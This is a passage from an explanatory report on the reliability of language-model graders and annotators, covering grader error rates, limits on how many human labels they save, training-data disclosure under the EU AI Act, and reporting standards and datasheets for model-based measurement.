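If the grader is right 98% of the time, the same system's score rises to 93% with the same answers. A developer who changed graders between two releases could mistake those seven points for progress. OpenAI warns that changes in graders are one reason not to compare scores across its system cards. A developer can avoid the mistake by regrading the old system's answers with the new grader.

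### Reliability figures that describe the test

Evaluators who lack human labels sometimes borrow reliability statistics from educational testing. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows how three of these statistics can be mistaken for measures of the grader. Zhu constructed short answers to science questions, so the correct verdicts were known, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 check each answer against a list of ten points. The model returned usable verdicts on 180 answers and was wrong on 4.7% of the points.

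The first statistic, the Kuder–Richardson coefficient (KR-20), measures whether answers that include one point on the list also tend to include the others. With K points and an average correlation $\bar r$ between them, it is approximately

$$\frac{K\bar r}{1+(K-1)\bar r}.$$

Here $K$ was 10 and $\bar r$ was 0.098, which gives a coefficient of 0.52. A perfect grader would have received the same figure, since the correct verdicts also give 0.52, so the low value does not show that the grader was unreliable. The coefficient was low because, in the answers Zhu wrote, including one point was only weakly related to including the others. In simulations with Claude's error rate held fixed, changing the mix of answers moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68.

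The other two statistics concern a pass mark. The dependability index compares squared distances from the pass mark, although it looks like a probability of deciding correctly. Livingston–Lewis accuracy treats the ten points as a sample from a longer list, and counts the luck of that sample as error. This table uses a pass mark of five points:

| Statistic | Claude's verdicts | Correct verdicts |
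|---|---|---|
| KR-20 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Dependability index | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Livingston–Lewis accuracy | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Share of pass/fail decisions that are right | 0.93 | 1.00 |

On two of the borrowed statistics, Claude did better than a perfect grader. Zhu objects on related grounds to the 0.7 threshold that Choi and colleagues set for a grader's consistency, because measured consistency also depends on how much the graded texts differ in quality. The experiment covers one grader and artificial answers, but the argument doesn't depend on either. If only one grader with one prompt has marked the answers, no calculation on its verdicts alone can separate its errors from the properties of the test. With correct labels, simple error rates show that Claude was too lenient. It accepted 10.4% of the points that were missing and rejected 0.1% of those that were present.

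### How many human labels can a grader save?

A grader's uncorrected verdicts can rank the best systems in the wrong order. Suppose a grader marks 100 yes-or-no questions using its own answers, 80 of which are right. Model A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, and model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more. The grader marks every extra right answer as wrong and every shared mistake as right. Model A therefore scores 95 and model B scores 85, although A answered 85 questions correctly and B answered 95.

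The correction described in the last section fixes this, but it requires human labels for each model. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a grader's verdicts are right no more often than the graded model's answers, even the best unbiased correction can at most halve the number of human labels needed.

For an intuition, suppose a new model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the grader makes 100 mistakes in marking them. At best, it catches all 100 wrong answers and also flags 100 right ones. The other 800 answers contain no errors, but each flag is only as informative as a coin toss, and it takes human labels to find out how many flags are justified. The squared correlation ρ² between the grader's verdicts and the correct ones is then 0.44. Each human label is worth at most

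$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2} = 1.8$$

labels used without the grader. If the grader instead misses 50 wrong answers and flags 50 right ones, the figure is only 1.25. As the graded model approaches perfection, the best case approaches 2 but never exceeds it, even with unlimited machine verdicts.

The proof assumes that every answer is equally likely to receive a human label, that each answer is either right or wrong, and that grading is about as hard as answering. A grader that makes half as many mistakes as the graded model could reduce the number of labels needed to a quarter. Dorner and colleagues tested graders that gave right-or-wrong verdicts on a knowledge exam and on chatbot comparisons. The number of labels needed fell by more than half only when the best models of the time graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. When the grader gave probabilities on the exam instead, the number also fell by slightly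 more than half for Llama 3 70B, which was still less accurate than the grader.

### Where graders are most useful

The limit described by Dorner and colleagues matters less when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. A model grading a mathematics answer against a reference solution only has to decide whether two results match, which it may do well even if it couldn't have solved the problem. Stylistic preferences also have less influence on grades for such tasks.

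Scale is the strongest argument for graders in safety testing. OpenAI's replays produced about 108,000 results, which would take people some 9,000 hours to read at five minutes each. A random sample of 500 of Astra's results would probably include none of the 34 serious cases, which made up 0.06% of the total. Graders can also be cheap. Jev gave about 5,000 verdicts in 29 seconds for six cents, and its accuracy was significantly worse than a language model's in only 4 of 27 comparisons.

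Some graders also agree with people about as well as people agree with one another. On a set of answers to technical questions, the best grader that Yang and colleagues tested agreed with the human labels at 0.62, on a scale where 1 is perfect, while the humans agreed with one another at 0.56. On PandaLM, people agreed with one another clearly more than the grader agreed with them, at 0.92 against 0.75.

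A fixed grader is also consistent enough to compare two versions of a system, because any general strictness or leniency affects both. The comparison becomes unreliable if the developer trained only the newer version on the grader's own answers, since the grader may then score that version higher for its style.

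## What do developers and researchers disclose, and what should they?

An evaluator can avoid a grader whose answers helped train the model it grades only if the developer discloses whose answers it used. Developers seldom publish much about their training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators, a dozen of which concern how the company obtained its data. The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024, and training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about. No company adequately reported how much its training data overlaps with the tests it runs on its models.

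The drop from 58 to 40 overstates the decline in transparency. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, the team made several indicators stricter in 2025 and scored four companies for the first time. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, the four new companies, all scored poorly, while the other nine averaged about 49. Some of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs published how much computing went into its model in 2024 but did not do so in 2025. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report when the team approached them also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

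### The European summaries

In the European Union, disclosure is a legal duty. Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires companies that put a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content, covering both pretraining and post-training. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain. For a language model, the main items are:

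- the amount of text, in one of three ranges (under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more);
- the languages, the types of content and the latest date of collection;
- the name of every large public dataset, meaning one that makes up more than 3% of the public datasets used;
- the names of the developer's web crawlers, the period in which they ran, and the top 10% of the sites they copied, ranked by amount of content;
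- whether the developer used licensed data, users' data or text written by other models, and which models on the market wrote it.

Developers don't have to reveal the exact mix of sources or list individual works, because the Commission wanted to protect trade secrets. The duty began on 2 August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market by then. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

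Few developers had published summaries of their training content by mid-January 2026, when Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) could find only five for *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. They developed a grading scheme with 242 checks and two overall grades, one for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and one for usefulness (whether people can find, understand and act on it).

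Blankvoort and Pandit work at the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, which has continued to track public summaries since. Five days after enforcement began, the lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported average grades of about C for transparency and C− to D for usefulness. No developer had named the websites it crawled, although the template calls for this. Most mentioned Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without giving the version, so nobody could look up which pages they had used.

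By early December 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries, 64 of them graded. These are some of the grades:

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
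| Claude Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

Only 11 of the 64 got better than a C+ for usefulness, and none of those came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. The group also lists 46 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol, that it thinks need a summary and don't have one. That list is preliminary, since a model built on another may not need a full summary of its own. The group, citing the news site Euractiv, reports that the AI Office is investigating whether developers have complied.

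Since 1 January 2026, a similar California law, AB 2013, has required developers of generative AI to post a high-level description of their training datasets, including the period in which the data were collected.

### What a complete summary would tell a researcher

Suppose the developer of the model that labels the 10,000 news articles filled in every field of the European template. The latest collection date would show which articles appeared too late for the model to have trained on them. The list of websites might show whether the model had trained on the newspapers that published the articles. The names of the models that supplied training text would also help researchers choose a second model to check the labels, because a closely related model is a poor check.

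The researcher still would not know how the documents in the corpus discuss tariffs. Two developers could list the same newspaper even if one kept mostly its editorials and the other mostly its business pages. The template has no field for the political stance of the sources or for the number of documents from each decade, so a historian couldn't tell whether the 1930s were well covered or almost absent.

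The rules also require little detail about small public datasets. OLMo 3's left-leaning post-training examples, for instance, were less than 0.1% the size of its pretraining text. A public dataset of that relative size would fall far below the 3% threshold, so a developer that used it would only have to describe it in general terms.

When a model's training corpus is open, researchers can examine it directly. They could sample 1,000 documents that mention tariffs, have readers label the stance of each, and count how many come from each decade. This wouldn't prove that the documents caused the model to produce any particular label, but it would suggest which biases to test for.

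### Open and closed models

For many models that people call "open", the developers publish the weights but not the training data. Among developers of open-weight models, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 points in the 2025 index, while the more influential DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30.

Open weights help with replication because nobody can withdraw a copy that a researcher has stored. *Risk or Chance?* (2024) warned that commercial models could become unavailable to people repeating a study, and access to Claude Sonnet 4 later ended before the essay-scoring audit was finished. But a stored copy doesn't guarantee identical output. Coqueret and colleagues point out that the result also depends on the hardware and other software, so the researcher has to record those as well.

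Closed models aren't always better than open ones. In August the AI Accountability Lab cited press reports that some open-weight Chinese models seemed to match American ones in ability. When a closed model does label more accurately, which is the usual argument for using one, the same number of human labels gives a more precise estimate.

A good validation sample makes the choice of model less important. If the provider withdraws the model, another team can label the same articles with a different one, correct the results with the same human labels, and expect roughly the same answer. The original researcher can test this before publication with an open-weight model. A study without a validation sample lacks this fallback. A study of where a model's opinions come from also needs a model with an open training corpus.

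### Reporting standards for researchers

Coqueret and colleagues propose a reporting standard for economics articles and their replication packages, based on the idea that a model's outputs are draws from a distribution, not fixed measurements. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* lists what to report for prompted models: the exact version, the prompt, the temperature and other sampling settings, the software, and the date of access if the model was hosted. Researchers should also release their data, repeat the task, and report how much the results varied. They should run more repeats when the outputs are more uncertain.

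These details let others rebuild the instrument. Desai and colleagues also want papers to define the construct, justify that definition and report several kinds of evidence for validity. The paper has to include the definition even when the prompt doesn't need to. They recommend a formal codebook, trained annotators, several labels per item and a chance-corrected measure of agreement.

Desai and colleagues reviewed 50 measurement tasks and found that papers reported the rule for extracting answers from the model's output for only 6 of them. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) found that one small model wrapped 211 of its 612 verdicts in formatting marks that their extraction program was set to reject. A more tolerant program might have kept them all, so two researchers with the same model and prompt could have ended up with very different datasets.

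### A datasheet for model graders

Usami and colleagues propose a datasheet for model graders that choose between two answers, similar to the datasheets of measured properties that manufacturers publish for electronic sensors. One property is "dark current", which in a camera is the signal the sensor produces with no light. In a grader, it is how often the model picks a winner when both answers are empty or identical.

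The next test uses pairs of answers that differ in wording but not in quality, each shown in both orders. A grader that doesn't declare a tie may like one wording better, or it may like whichever answer comes first. The datasheet separates these:

$$\text{false preference} = \text{stable} + \text{positional} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{one-sided}.$$

Suppose a grader judges 100 such pairs in both orders. It picks the same answer both times for 10 pairs, the same position both times for 20, and a winner in only one order for 6. It declares a tie both times for the rest. The rate of false preference is 10% + 20% + 3% = 33%, with the 6 pairs counted as half, and most of it comes from position. Swapping the order and averaging would remove the positional part but not the 10% from pairs where the grader picks the same answer both times.

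To measure sensitivity, Usami and colleagues wrote answers that contain between zero and five required points. In each pair, the better answer includes everything in the worse one plus at least one more point, so it is clear which one the grader should pick. The datasheet gives the smallest difference at which the grader picks the better answer at least 75% of the time.

The last property is how readily the grader declares a tie, which depends on the prompt. In a test on 102 pairs from a public benchmark, Qwen2.5-32B never picked a winner between identical answers, with or without an instruction to choose one only for a material difference in quality. But on pairs where the benchmark rated one answer better, adding that instruction cut its correct verdicts from 168 to 120 out of 204, mostly by turning them into ties. It also cut wrong verdicts from 35 to 16, so a developer who minds mistakes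 more than ties might still prefer to include it. Qwen3.8 and gpt-oss-120b lost only 2 and 5 correct verdicts on the same pairs, so an evaluator can learn little about one model and prompt from a datasheet for another.

Overall figures can hide poor results on one kind of task. On a further 485 pairs, Qwen3.5-35B with the strict prompt agreed with the benchmark in 80% of its verdicts, but in only 38% of those about following precise instructions. A datasheet should therefore report results for each kind of task.

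### A checklist for the news articles

The main recommendations fit into one table. The entries describe the running example, with invented details where the earlier sections gave none.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Construct | Uncertainty about the economy that the article ties to something a government does or fails to do. Foreign governments don't count. The full codebook is in the appendix. |
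| Instrument | Hosted model, version of 14 September 2026, used on 3 and 4 October. Temperature zero, one request per article. The full prompt is in the appendix. |
| Reading rule | The digit after "EPU=". The model refused 12 articles, which the readers labelled instead. |
| Choice of prompt | Three prompts tried on 100 separate articles. The appendix gives the results for all three. |
| Training data | The developer's summary gives a latest collection date of March 2026 and no list of websites. Every article is older, so the model may remember the events. |
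| Validation sample | 300 further articles, drawn at random from the same archive. Three trained readers labelled each one, and the majority label counted. |
| Error rates | The model flagged 86% of relevant articles and 12% of irrelevant ones. |
| Stability | A second run changed 0.9% of the labels. An open-weight model gave a corrected share of 25%. |
| Result | 30% before correction and 24% after it (95% interval: 20% to 28%). |
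| Known biases | The model flags too many alarmed stories about other subjects. In a swap test, naming a left-wing governing party instead of a right-wing one raised the share by 6 points. |
| Not tested | Whether the errors differ between newspapers or decades, and whether they depend on the country in the news. |
| Stored files | Code, raw outputs, article identifiers and human labels, in a public repository. |

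The party effect doesn't undermine the 24%, because the correction already allows for the model's average error in this archive. The researcher should still report it, because it would matter to anyone who reused the labels to compare left-wing and right-wing governments. Similarly, without the "not tested" entry, a reader might assume that the labels are good enough to compare newspapers.

Researchers who use a model as a grader should also report its false preferences, its sensitivity, and any known family relationship to the models it grades. For annotation, a simple equivalent of the test with identical answers is to have the model label a hundred recipes and weather reports and count how often it answers "EPU=1".

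### Journal rules, and whether disclosure is enough

Journals already have rules on sharing data and code. Under the American Economic Association's *Data and Code Availability Policy*, a data editor checks whether the results can be reproduced. If authors can't meet a requirement for reasons beyond their control, the editors may relax it and note this in the article, but the authors must still disclose the source of the data to the data editor. A withdrawn model might qualify for this exception. *Curation and Reproducibility in an Artificial Intelligence World* describes the standard solution in economics as depositing the code and any shareable data in a trusted repository and explaining how others can obtain the rest.

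NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has authors complete a checklist, which *Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve* (2026) reprints. Under it, authors may use closed models, but other researchers should have some way to reproduce or verify the results. Desai and colleagues want social science journals to go further and adopt explicit guidelines that require authors to report the whole instrument, how they define the construct, and their evidence for validity. They compare this to survey research, where journals already expect authors to report question wording and the sampling procedure.

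One objection is that disclosure alone changes little. Researchers could publish every detail of the crisis-counter described earlier, and the data editor would reproduce the result perfectly, but the labels would still be wrong. Documentation can even make a poor measurement seem more trustworthy than it is. Usami and colleagues warn that people may mistake an audit of a grader for a certificate, and they acknowledge that nobody has shown their audit leads to better decisions.

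The objection holds for settings and version numbers, which let people repeat a measurement but don't show whether it is any good. It applies much less to the stored labels and article identifiers. A reader who doubts the 24% can draw a few hundred of the articles at random, have people label them using the published codebook, and compare their labels with the model's, even if the model is no longer available.
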